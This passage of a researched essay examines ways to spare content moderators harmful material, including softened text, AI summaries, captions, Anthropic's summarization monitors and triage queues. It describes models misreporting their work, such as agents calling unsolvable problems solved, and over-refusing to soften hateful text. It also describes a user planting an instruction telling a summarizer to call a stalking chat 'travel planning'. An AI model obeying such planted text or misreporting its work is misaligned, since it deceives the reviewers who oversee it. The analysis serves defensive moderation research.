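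2.02 × 0.28 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.18

in either direction. The full system's nine-point advantage could therefore be a nine-point loss or a gain of 27 points. Masking was eight points worse than the control, and the true loss could be as much as a quarter of all violations. A non-significant result from groups this small is poor evidence that masking is safe.

The preparation also made the task easier than real moderation. People had marked the targets and offensive phrases, and the researchers had picked the best rewrites by hand and selected comments that made sense without the news article. A live system would have to find the phrases itself and show whatever the model produced, so it would probably do worse. Professional moderators with detailed rules might do better than these mostly inexperienced participants, but nobody has tested that.

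### Milder ratings and absorbed opinions

All three shielded groups rated the hateful comments as less severe than the control group did, by about 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 5. Soral and colleagues found a similar effect in students, who judged hate speech less offensive after exposure to it. The cause may be quite different from desensitization, though, because softening changes the text itself, and a lower rating may fairly describe a milder sentence.

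The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by asking everyone to rate a few original comments at the end. If softening had affected only the text, all the groups should have given the originals similar ratings.

People who saw softened phrases gave hateful comments lower severity ratings than the control group did, but deleted slightly more of them. They knew that the tool had toned down the comments and may have corrected for it. This correction would be unreliable because reviewers would have to guess how much worse the original was, and they might stop correcting after months of reading softened text. If a platform used severity ratings to set penalties, the lower ratings could also mean that a user gets a warning for words that deserved a ban.

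Several participants said the changes kept them from absorbing hateful opinions. While reading unmodified comments during recruitment, one had worried that "I might start to think like the people who wrote them", but worried less after seeing softened ones. A control group participant who read attacks on some baseball players began to wonder whether the players had done something wrong.

These accounts make a real benefit plausible, but the researchers didn't measure attitudes toward the targeted groups before and after the task. Softening could also have the opposite effect if politer language makes a prejudiced claim sound reasonable. Some participants who saw softened comments said they judged the argument more than the words and kept what seemed to be logical criticism.

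### Does softened text keep its meaning?

Research on automatic detoxification, the rewriting of offensive text in acceptable language, better shows how rewrites turn out when they aren't hand-picked. *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) used GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 10,500 harmful Arabic posts, with eight versions of each. Three native speakers checked all the versions of 300 posts and found that 86 to 93 percent of the rewrites kept the meaning and 12 to 25 percent added something new, depending on the model and dialect.

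Every rewrite in the dataset scored at least 0.75 for similarity to its original, so a cut-off of 0.7 would have rejected none of them, including those that had lost the meaning. *HateBuffer* used a different embedding model, so its scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that sentences scoring above 0.7 have the same meaning, as *LLM in the Loop* (2025) does. El-Haj warns that similar embeddings can hide a change in target, sarcasm or stance.

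Even a successful rewrite may be useless to a moderator. One example in *AraDetox* changes "No, you are the dog, you pig" to "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner". The rewrite keeps the criticism, which is right if the aim is to help someone argue politely. But it removes the comparison to animals, and comparing people to animals can be a violation in itself.

The same conflict appears in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), an entry in a detoxification competition. Given a message demanding to know the size of someone's breasts, its model changed only the slang word for them. The paper treats this as a failure and suggests "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop" instead. For a moderator, the model's version is much better, because the paper's suggestion hides the sexual harassment. The model did worse with an obscene insult against New Zealanders,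 which it changed to "New Zealanders need to get a mention".

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) compared softening only the offensive phrase, as *HateBuffer* does, with rewriting the whole comment. The test used 60 English sentences, a small language model and phrases that people had marked. Thirty-one raters chose the better detoxified version. The full rewrite won on 39 sentences and the local edit on 15, and six had no clear winner.

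Raters' preferences between local edits and broad rewrites shouldn't guide a moderation tool, because raters often rejected local edits for leaving too much of the harm in place. For example, the local edit of "You're a fucking waste of space" removed only the swear word, while the broad rewrite changed the sentence to "You don't seem to be contributing much right now". Raters preferred the rewrite, but a moderator would need the local edit to recognize the attack.

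Local edits can go badly wrong too. In another of Park's examples, a one-word change reversed the meaning, turning "That was a dumb comment" into "That was a thoughtful comment". A stronger model would probably make this mistake less often.

Using another model to check the edits isn't dependable either. When Park had GPT-4o choose between the versions, it agreed with the raters on 29 of the 43 sentences where both had a clear preference. That is barely better than chance, given how often both chose the broad rewrite.

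A moderation tool would instead need to be told to remove the slurs but keep the hatred recognizable. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) gave GPT-4 nearly the same task, to produce test material for detection software. The model reworded 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets as insinuation, stereotypes or coded language. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept 375 in which the hateful meaning and the target had survived. They may have rejected some usable ones because they wanted high-quality examples, but a live tool would have to show a reviewer something for all 1,000 tweets.

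Sometimes the model refuses to produce a softened version. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models and found that they disproportionately refused to soften the most toxic comments and those aimed at nationality, religion or political ideology. A tool that showed the original after each refusal would therefore expose reviewers to some of the worst material. Translating English comments into Chinese, softening them and translating them back greatly reduced refusals, but each translation adds a risk of changing a slur or the comment's target.

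### When the exact word decides

Even a faithful paraphrase can remove the evidence a reviewer needs when the rule depends on a particular word. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans attacks on people based on characteristics such as race, religion or sex, but not attacks on concepts or institutions. The reviewer therefore has to know who or what is being attacked, which a gray box over the target can hide. One *HateBuffer* participant said she wouldn't have considered the comment about Korea's downfall hateful if the hidden word had been "criminals".

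In a 2021 case from Myanmar, Facebook removed a post that used profanity about "ta-yote", a Burmese word that can mean either China or Chinese people. All four reviewers thought the post broke the rules. The Oversight Board restored it because the text around the word was about the Chinese state's policy in Hong Kong. The reviewers got this wrong even though they could see the word. Masking it would have made a correct decision even less likely, and a label such as "nationality" would have pointed them toward the wrong answer.

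Masking creates another problem when a comment uses a slur to name its target, because the box then covers the violation as well as the target. In interviews, participants who had seen masked or softened comments looked back over their decisions and wanted to delete some comments they had kept. Many of these contained slurs, including ones for Chinese and Japanese people. Participants with the full system could check for slurs by opening the original text, but some did so far more often than others. Half of those interviewed opened originals often, while one revealed an offensive phrase only twice because avoiding the rest was less stressful.

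Reviewers also need to know who is using a slur and why. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta wrongly removed, including one in which a drag queen used a Greek slur for gay men about herself. Softening that word might have led a moderator to correctly keep the post, but it would also have hidden that the moderator needed to decide whether her use of the slur was allowed. The same softening could hide a violation in an advertisement, because Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertisers ban slurs in any context.

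The surrounding text can matter just as much. In the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*, a moderator removed one image from an Argentine protest poem because it contained two slurs. The moderator couldn't see the other seven images, which showed that the poem was criticizing the government and public indifference. Nobody had hidden those images to protect the moderator, but a tool that showed only the softened sentence could cause the same mistake.

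Coded language is the hardest case because the decisive word may look harmless. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts that Meta's software and human reviewers had left up. In one, a user responded to a video about a racist incident in Ireland by looking forward to "some glorious fun" in the street with "all the" monkey emojis. If software replaced the emojis with "people", the comment would seem harmless. *Text Detoxification* (2025) also lists emojis among the things its model handled poorly.

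The campaign group CyberWell cites "juice" and "tiny hat" as code for Jews. A softening tool that failed to detect the code might leave "juice" unchanged, and an informed moderator could still recognize it. But if the tool reworded the whole sentence and replaced "juice" with "soft drinks", even an expert could not recognize the code.

For known slurs, a label may be safer than a euphemism. A moderator who reads "[slur for Japanese people]" would know that the comment contains a slur and whom it targets, without seeing the word. If Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce are right about word forms, this should also reduce the emotional reaction. Nobody appears to have tested such labels with moderators. A label would be enough to reject an advertisement, but for an ordinary post moderators would still need the context and sometimes the exact word. Code words such as "juice" need no label because they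 aren't distressing to read.

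## AI summaries and descriptions in place of the original

Unlike text softening, which leaves most of a comment on the screen, an AI summary can replace the original entirely. A reviewer might then judge a beheading video or an hour of abusive chat from a few sentences. This could protect reviewers better than any blur, but their decisions would depend on which details the model includes.

The simplest substitute for the original is a caption, a written description of a picture or video. A conversation summary condenses what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other. A model can also summarize each interaction and then summarize those summaries, so a reviewer can see what one person did over several weeks.

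In an invented 40-message conversation, a man talks to a chatbot mostly about insomnia and a breakup. In message 9, he mentions that a court has ordered him to stay away from his former partner. In message 31, he asks which train she probably takes home from her new office. Mentioning the court order breaks no rule, and the question would be harmless from someone meeting a friend. A reviewer needs to see both messages to recognize possible stalking. "The user discusses a breakup and asks about trains" is an accurate summary, but most reviewers would close the case after reading it.

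### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Single actions are hard to judge in this setting. Clicking a button could be part of testing a website, or part of a click farm that cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic looks for such patterns:

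1. A model reads one interaction, meaning everything the user sent and everything Claude produced, including images. This can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens, covering the user's intent, any real-world outcome and details such as the language.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user. It writes a report on the kinds of use and the possible harms, with citations to representative interactions.
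3. The instructions define tiers of harm, with examples. The model assigns a tier, which helps determine whether a person looks at the report.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If they agree that it points to a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The model is also instructed to flag obvious harm that the definitions don't cover. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

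Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm and 98 percent complete enough. These are good scores, but they don't show how many violations a reviewer would miss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations break the rules. If 2 percent of the summaries are seriously incomplete, those 20 summaries could cover all of the violations or none of them.

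The workflow can't fully resolve this either. Reviewers opened the originals after a report suggested a violation. If the model left a violation out of the report, reviewers would have had no reason to open the original, and the case would count as correctly cleared.

Summarizing summaries adds a further risk, because the second stage can't recover a detail that the first left out. A click farm is still easy to find, since almost every summary will mention clicking. But if the man mentions the court order on Monday and asks about the train on Thursday, the model summarizes Monday's conversation without Thursday's and may leave the order out.

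### Clio and patterns across many users

Clio, another Anthropic system, looks for patterns across many users, whereas hierarchical summarization usually concerns one. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) lists the distress of human reviewers as one reason for building the system, along with privacy and the millions of messages sent each day.

Clio first extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its language or a short statement of what the user wanted. It turns these statements into embeddings and sorts them with k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is close to the center of its group. A model then reads a sample of the statements in each group and writes a title and description. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore on a map. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

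For general research, Clio instructs the model to leave out private information, excludes groups with too few users, and has a second model check the descriptions. These protections may be incomplete, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from this kind of output. They can also conflict with moderation, where a target's name or workplace may be the most important fact in a conversation. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum group size and the second model's check, and authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts.

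Clio has found abuse that would be invisible in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. Clio also helped find weaknesses in Anthropic's automatic classifiers. In a group of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, the classifiers had flagged only 60 percent of the conversations.

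In one test of Clio by Tamkin and colleagues, people compared 200 conversation summaries with the originals and judged 96 percent accurate. The figure was 93 percent for the 100 conversations from ordinary use and 98 percent for the 100 that had triggered Anthropic's safety software. Because the second group was small, its true error rate could be as high as about 7 percent.

The second test used artificial conversations whose topics were already known. Clio put 94 percent of about 19,500 ordinary conversations in the right broad category, but only 84 percent of a similar number on topics such as violent extremism and illegal drugs. The gap is probably due in part to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, overlapping categories, and lower-quality test conversations, which Claude had also written.

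Clio could save a reviewer from reading thousands of similar conversations to understand a trend. It can't replace reviewing individual cases, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

### What a summary can get wrong

When people checked Clio's summaries, the main problem they found was that the model sometimes left out some of the user's requests in long conversations on several topics. It usually kept the more harmful ones, which is reassuring as long as the model detects the harm. Software had already rated the conversations in the high-scoring half as dangerous, but it might miss the danger in a question about a train.

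Models also give some parts of a text more weight than others. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four fairly small or old models summarize news interviews and product reviews. They divided each text into thirds and compared the embedding of each third with that of the summary. In about 6 percent of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. A threat at the end of a long, friendly conversation could get lost this way.

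One tested remedy is to summarize each third separately, at about the same length. This should help with a threat at the end, but not much with the stalking case, because messages 9 and 31 would fall into different thirds and neither looks important without the other.

Made-up content seems less common. Sumers and colleagues defined accuracy as the absence of such content, so about 4 percent of their summaries had a serious problem with it. That is still a lot if the reviewer never opens the original. If a model adds a threat that the man never made, the reviewer can't tell and may ban him or report him to the police.

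A model can also use only facts from the original and still state them too broadly. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for three changes: dropping a limit such as "75 percent of patients", restating a past result as a general truth in the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

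Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Asking the model to avoid inaccuracies raised that number to 80. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. The results varied greatly between models, and Claude models did comparatively well.

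These were scientific texts, and some of the changes would be harmless in content moderation, but tense and quantity often matter there too. Summarizing "He followed her once, in March" as "the user follows his former partner" turns one past event into a continuing one. Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, may help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7.

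AI summaries appear to shift tone in either direction, although the usual worry is that they will make hateful or frightening material sound mild. Across the models and texts that Alessa and colleagues tested, 22 percent of summaries had a different sentiment from the original. For news interviews, 9 to 13 percent of all summaries, depending on the model, turned a negative original neutral, and 7 to 9 percent turned a neutral original negative. Another model assigned the sentiment labels, so some of these shifts may be labeling errors.

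*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with summaries written by people. The models' summaries often contained more framing, which is the selection and emphasis that shape how readers interpret an event. A moderation team therefore can't correct for a summary's tone by assuming that the original is always somewhat worse.

Some fixes for tone would be harmful in content review. Alessa and colleagues tried a method that makes the model less likely to choose words with negative associations. This may keep a product review from sounding too harsh, but a summary of a rape threat needs such words.

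A model may also refuse to describe the material or become vague about it. When Im and colleagues asked nine models to soften hateful text, between 3 and 32 percent of the answers were refusals or included unwanted moral commentary, depending on the model and the dataset. In one dataset, only about a fifth of the refused texts contained swear words, so removing profanity beforehand wouldn't solve the problem. Summarizing is a different task, however, and the study's one-sentence instruction didn't explain the purpose of the rewrite. A summarizer told that it is assisting a moderator might refuse less often.

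A vague description is worse than an outright refusal because it looks like an answer, so the reviewer may not realize that something is missing. "Sensitive relationship content", for example, could describe an affair, a suicide threat or the stalking case. When people checked Clio's titles for groups of flagged conversations, they judged about 4 percent inaccurate, most often because the title was too general about the type of harm.

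The last problem is that users may try to manipulate the summarizer. The man could include a message telling any AI system that summarizes the conversation to describe it as travel planning. A language model receives both its instructions and the conversation as text, so it may follow a command that appears in the conversation. Someone could hide a similar command in an image or a video's subtitles. A reviewer who read the original would probably find the message suspicious, but a reviewer who sees only the summary can't notice it.

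Anthropic keeps its summarizer's exact instructions secret to make such attacks harder. Sumers and colleagues don't report how often the attacks succeed, so it is unclear how much the secrecy helps.

### When a caption misdescribes a picture

Captions share these problems, and they can also be wrong because the model misidentified what is in the picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all the models' wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures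 than with text.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these percentages aren't error rates for ordinary captions. Still, some moderation decisions require counting objects and noticing small differences. A caption may have to establish how many people are in a room, or whether someone is holding a phone or a gun.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, includes a picture of a person who faces the viewer but looks to the left. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, each answered three times out of three that the person was looking toward the viewer. In content moderation, the direction of someone's gaze can help show whether they knew they were being filmed. A mistaken caption such as "a woman looks into the camera" might lead a reviewer to think that a secretly recorded video was consensual.

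Video is harder still because the caption must also cover sound and the order of events. A model that described only the pictures would miss the shot in Janine's nail-gun video. A reviewer can't tell from a short description whether the model found nothing important in the sound or never processed it.

### Deciding from a model's account

Reviewers might notice errors in summaries and correct for them, so finding errors doesn't show that reviewers' judgment suffers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in which 80 online workers each judged whether 20 difficult factual claims were true. Some saw only the claim, while others also saw either ten Wikipedia passages or a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages.

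| | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | Not compared | 2.53 | 1.01 |

On average, people did as well with the explanations as with the passages, and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, which suggests they weren't spotting the errors. Several said an explanation was convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

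ChatGPT was right about 78 percent of the claims, and today's models would do much better. If people's accuracy in each situation stayed the same, they would judge claims more accurately with explanations than with passages whenever the model was right more than about 70 percent of the time. With a model that was right 95 percent of the time, they would be 84 percent accurate with explanations and 78 percent accurate with passages.

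The best argument for summaries is that a good model could improve reviewers' average accuracy and spare them the material. But this assumes that reviewers wouldn't become more trusting as the model improved. They might, and the remaining mistakes could then be even harder for them to catch.

The comparison also favors explanations more than moderation would, because the Wikipedia passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5 percent of the claims, whereas an original post or conversation at least contains everything the summarizer had. ChatGPT's explanations included a verdict, which can sway people by itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a purely descriptive summary.

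*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 278 people rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash, after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The researchers varied which came first and whether each was positive or negative. The summary influenced people more when they read it first. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second, and when the two conflicted, the reviews influenced people more than the summary did.

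A moderator who reads a misleading summary and then opens the original may largely recover from the bad first impression. But everyone in the experiment read the reviews, while moderators who are shielded by summaries will leave many originals unopened. Participants also often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so a manager who asks moderators whether they rely too heavily on summaries may get honest but wrong answers.

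Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. If the same is true in moderation, a summary that exaggerates the harm may cause more wrong decisions than one that plays it down. Wang and colleagues cite research by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries made polarized discussions look evenly split. A summary that describes a harassment campaign as "a heated exchange between two users" could mislead a moderator in a similar way.

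No published experiment appears to have measured both distress and accuracy in working moderators who judged material from AI summaries. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who do content work for AI safety, lists earlier research methods for reducing exposure, such as greyscale, blurred images, muted sound and playing Tetris after viewing, but AI summaries are not among them. *HateBuffer* measured both outcomes but tested softened comments, and most of its participants weren't moderators. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025), five experts rated the fluency and helpfulness of explanations that models had written to assist moderators, but those ratings can't show whether a moderator would reach the right decision.

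The benefit to reviewers' wellbeing is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one for images and video. Someone who reads "a man kills another man with a machete" doesn't see the wound or hear the screams, so they have fewer sights and sounds that could come back as intrusive memories. They still know what happened and may picture it. Summaries of hateful comments probably help less, since a useful summary still has to convey the hatred.

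### What the reviewer should see

The format of a summary affects which mistakes a reviewer can catch. The invented conversation could appear in any of these forms:

| Format | What the reviewer would see | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | "The user discusses a breakup and asks about trains" | The model leaves out the court order, and nothing shows the gap |
| Policy checklist | Identifiable target: yes. Unwanted contact: yes. Request for location or movements: yes | The danger doesn't fit any question on the list |
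| Quotations with locations | The sentences about the order and the train, with message numbers 9 and 31 | The model picks the wrong sentences |
| Stated uncertainty | "Possible stalking, low confidence" | The model is confident and wrong |
| Two separate summaries | One mentions the court order and the other doesn't | Both models miss it |

Free prose is the easiest format to read but the worst for deciding a single case. A checklist makes the model look for each fact the rule depends on. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a research review, describes a related tool that uses a model to point moderators to the relevant policy clauses. A good checklist would separate "no" from "not found" and "could not process", so that a reviewer knows when the model had no access to the sound. It should also let the model report dangers that nobody anticipated. Anthropic's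 summarizer would have missed the explosive ingredients if it could only have answered set questions.

When an answer includes a quotation, ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear in message 31, which catches invented quotations without showing the reviewer anything else. The software can't confirm that the quotation supports the conclusion, and the experiment by Si and colleagues showed that a badly used quotation can persuade workers. For pictures, the AI can mark the relevant area with a box instead. In one *HumanSightBench* case, a correct answer pointed to the wrong place, so a reviewer who opened only the marked area could miss the evidence.

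Quotations also expose the reviewer to some of the harmful material. This hardly matters in the stalking case. For graphic abuse, the interface could first show the checklist answer and the message number, and let the reviewer click to read the exact words.

Stated uncertainty is less dependable. Alessa and colleagues had models label their answers about news events as "high" or "low" confidence, but a model can be confidently wrong. Another approach is to run the summarizer several times and mark where its answers differ. This would catch many of the unstable answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, but not the error about the person's gaze, which each model made every time.

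Two summarizers can help if they make different mistakes. The chance that both miss a detail is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose summarizers A and B each miss the deciding detail in 5 percent of violations, or 50 in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it in 0.25 percent, or about 2 or 3 in 1,000. If B misses half of the details that A misses, both miss it in 2.5 percent, or 25 in 1,000. The gaze example, which involved four models from different developers, suggests that summarizers could well share mistakes. A team could estimate the overlap by running both summarizers on cases with settled answers before relying on the second one.

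Designers sometimes suggest having two models argue opposite sides. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of AI support for reporting illegal posts, mentions this option in its prompting instructions, with a person moderating the debate. Si and colleagues tested a simple version, in which ChatGPT explained both why each claim was true and why it was false. People relied less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate than people who read the passages.

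One reason may be that a model told to argue a false position has to make something up. When ChatGPT argued against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it wrote that the planet's 14 known moons contradicted the claim. For moderation, it seems better to have two models fill in the same checklist separately and show the reviewer where they disagree. If their answers conflict on a fact that would change the decision, the reviewer should open at least that part of the original.

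### Who writes the summary

A growing share of the material under review is the conduct of AI systems. An AI agent may spend hours editing files, running programs and sending messages, and can then write a convenient account of what it did. Reviewers shouldn't base their review on that account.

An agent's summary can mislead a reviewer even when the agent isn't trying to deceive. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes the only backup, mistaking it for an old copy. Its summary might read "removed outdated files". The same mistake caused both the deletion and the misleading summary, so the reviewer gets no hint from it that the backup is gone.

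An agent can also have the right information and report something else. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models sometimes recognize that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved. Training could encourage this if it rewards reports of success more reliably than it punishes false ones. An agent trying to hide something would also have a reason to leave it out of its report.

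A second model needs to summarize the underlying record rather than the first model's report, which already contains the false statement. Ordinary software can create that record by logging the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and the messages it sent, in a place where the agent can't edit them. The second model should then check the agent's own explanation against the log.

If the summarizer is a fresh copy of the agent's model, it hasn't spent hours on the task or already given an answer, but it may share the agent's blind spots. A model from another developer is likely to share fewer, though the gaze example shows that it can still make the same error.

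Anthropic's monitoring falls partway along this scale, because Claude summarizes interactions in which Claude operated the computer. This arrangement is fairly safe for the main purpose, which is to catch users who misuse the feature. But Sumers and colleagues also conclude from the monitoring that Claude regularly refuses requests that would break Anthropic's rules. This finding about Claude's conduct rests partly on Claude's own descriptions, but it is credible because people compared a sample of them with the original interactions.

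## Triage: which items reach a person, in what order and with what label

Triage is the strongest form of shielding because it can keep an item from reaching any reviewer, whereas a summary still shows a reviewer something about it. But triage also changes what remains in the queue, and people judge a queue of rare, difficult violations differently from one full of obvious ones.

### Matching and scoring

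The simplest form of triage is to look for files that someone has already judged. Software computes a hash, a short string of digits, for each known file and compares it with the hashes of new uploads. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel, so for pictures platforms tend to use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same after resizing or compression. Two pictures match if their hashes differ in only a few places.

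Matching works well for child sexual abuse images, because no caption can make them acceptable and no moderator needs to see the same one twice. It works badly for footage of a street shooting if a news organization and an admirer of the gunman both post it, because both copies match the same entry. It also does little for AI outputs, which are usually new.

Platforms score new material with a classifier, a model that estimates how likely each item is to break a rule. According to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), software usually removes items that score above a fixed threshold, leaves up those below a second, lower one, and sends the rest to people. Platforms can't avoid some sorting of this kind. The paper cites Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

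Building a classifier also exposes people to harmful material, because someone has to label the training examples. Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models*, had a person label 1,000 disturbing pictures and 1,000 harmless ones. Software then labeled 92.5 percent of the data by copying those labels to similar pictures. But the software may also copy any mistakes in the first 2,000 labels.

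### Letting a model choose the cases for people

Fixed thresholds use only an item's average expected harm, which can waste reviewers' time. Suppose a post should come down if its harm score is above zero. Every type A post scores −0.1. Among type B posts, 80 percent score −1 and 20 percent score +2, for an average of −0.4. Type A's average is closer to zero, so thresholds set around zero would send type A posts for review first. Yet a reviewer would keep all of them, just as the software would have. If the software keeps all type B posts, it allows an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units of harm per post that a reviewer could have prevented.

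Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm that weighs the expected loss if the software decides alone on a post, added up over the time the post stays visible, against the delay that one more post would cause for everything else in the queue. It sends the post to a person when the expected loss outweighs the delay, so it sends fewer posts when the queue is long.

Learning to defer means training a model to choose which cases go to people. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) explains that such a system compares people's past answers with the correct ones, so it can learn where people do better than the machine. During training, the system receives a penalty for the machine's error when the machine decides and for the person's error when it defers.

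Neither approach counts the reviewer's distress, but a designer could add it. The system would then defer only if

expected cost of a machine error > expected cost of a human error + cost of delay + harm from viewing.

Under this rule, the software would need a stronger reason to send a reviewer a beheading video than to send a rude comment. The last term is hard to set because nobody has measured the harm from viewing one more video. If designers set it too high, software would decide the most serious cases without human review.

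The best evidence that deferral can work comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and online workers judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote of the workers was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Sending only those sentences, 15 percent of the material, to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. This gain depended on the AI's confidence being a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

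Moderators can also directly control when the model defers to a person. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), they write rules for when to trust it. A team might let the model decide about spam but never about posts that mention suicide.

### What triage does to the queue

Suppose an AI product generates 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter sends 5,000 outputs to reviewers, including 950 of the harmful ones. The other 50 never reach a person, so reviewers can't correct the filter's mistakes. Only an audit sample drawn from all 100,000 outputs would reveal them. The model won't learn from them, because only reviewed items get human labels.

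The company then lets software decide the 600 clearest violations automatically.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items that reviewers see | 5,000 | 4,400 |
| Harmful items that reviewers see | 950 | 350 |
| Harmful share of the queue | 19% | 8% |
| Harmful items that never reach the queue | 50 | 50 |

Reviewers see 63 percent fewer harmful items, but their workload falls by only 12 percent, and the 350 items that remain are the hard ones.

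Whether the company catches more violations depends on how reviewers handle those 350. Say they used to catch 97 percent of the clear violations and 78 percent of the hard ones, or 582 + 273 = 855 in all. If the software gets all 600 clear cases right and the reviewers do as well as before, the total rises to 873. But if reviewers catch fewer than about 73 percent of the hard ones, the total falls below 855, and the company lets more violations through than before, even though it has spared reviewers a lot of distress.

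### Why people miss rare targets

Experiments give good reason to expect some drop. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target among other objects. When the share of displays with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with baggage scans, skin lesions and driving hazards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that training doesn't remove the effect in radiologists or airport security officers.

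A fall from 19 to 8 percent is much smaller than one from 50 to 1, so the extra misses should be fewer. Moderation also differs from searching for a letter or a gun. When blue dots became rarer in the experiments by Levari and colleagues, people called more dots blue, which is almost the opposite error. This is probably because Wolfe's participants had to find something they might overlook, while Levari's had to classify something in plain view. Moderators do both, so as violations become rarer, they may become too strict about a borderline insult in a one-line comment and also miss a two-second assault in a long video.

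Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of displays with frequent targets and telling people whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a gentler version on 102 students looking for a T among Ls. Only 10 percent of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. They added 50 displays with known targets, either scattered among the others or as part of a burst, and gave feedback on each. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below about 2 percent. A further experiment suggested the benefit came from making targets seem more common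 rather than from the feedback.

Inserting known violations conflicts with the purpose of triage when the material is harmful. A manager would have to insert 600, as many as the software removed, to bring the share of violations in the 4,400-item queue back to 19 percent. Milder test items would be easier on reviewers, but Becker and colleagues found that the benefit mostly didn't extend to targets unlike the inserted ones, so inserting known insults probably wouldn't help anyone notice a brief assault. Automatically clearing harmless items seems better. If software could safely drop 2,000 of them, the harmful share would rise from 8 to about 15 percent without adding any violations.

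Attention may matter as much as rarity in whether people miss a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays of colored letters and regularly asked whether their thoughts had drifted. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. This offers some hope for moderation, because it is easier to break up a dull stretch of work than to change how often people post violations. But participants reported their own mind wandering, and the search task was duller than reviewing most posts.

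### When the machine's verdict is wrong

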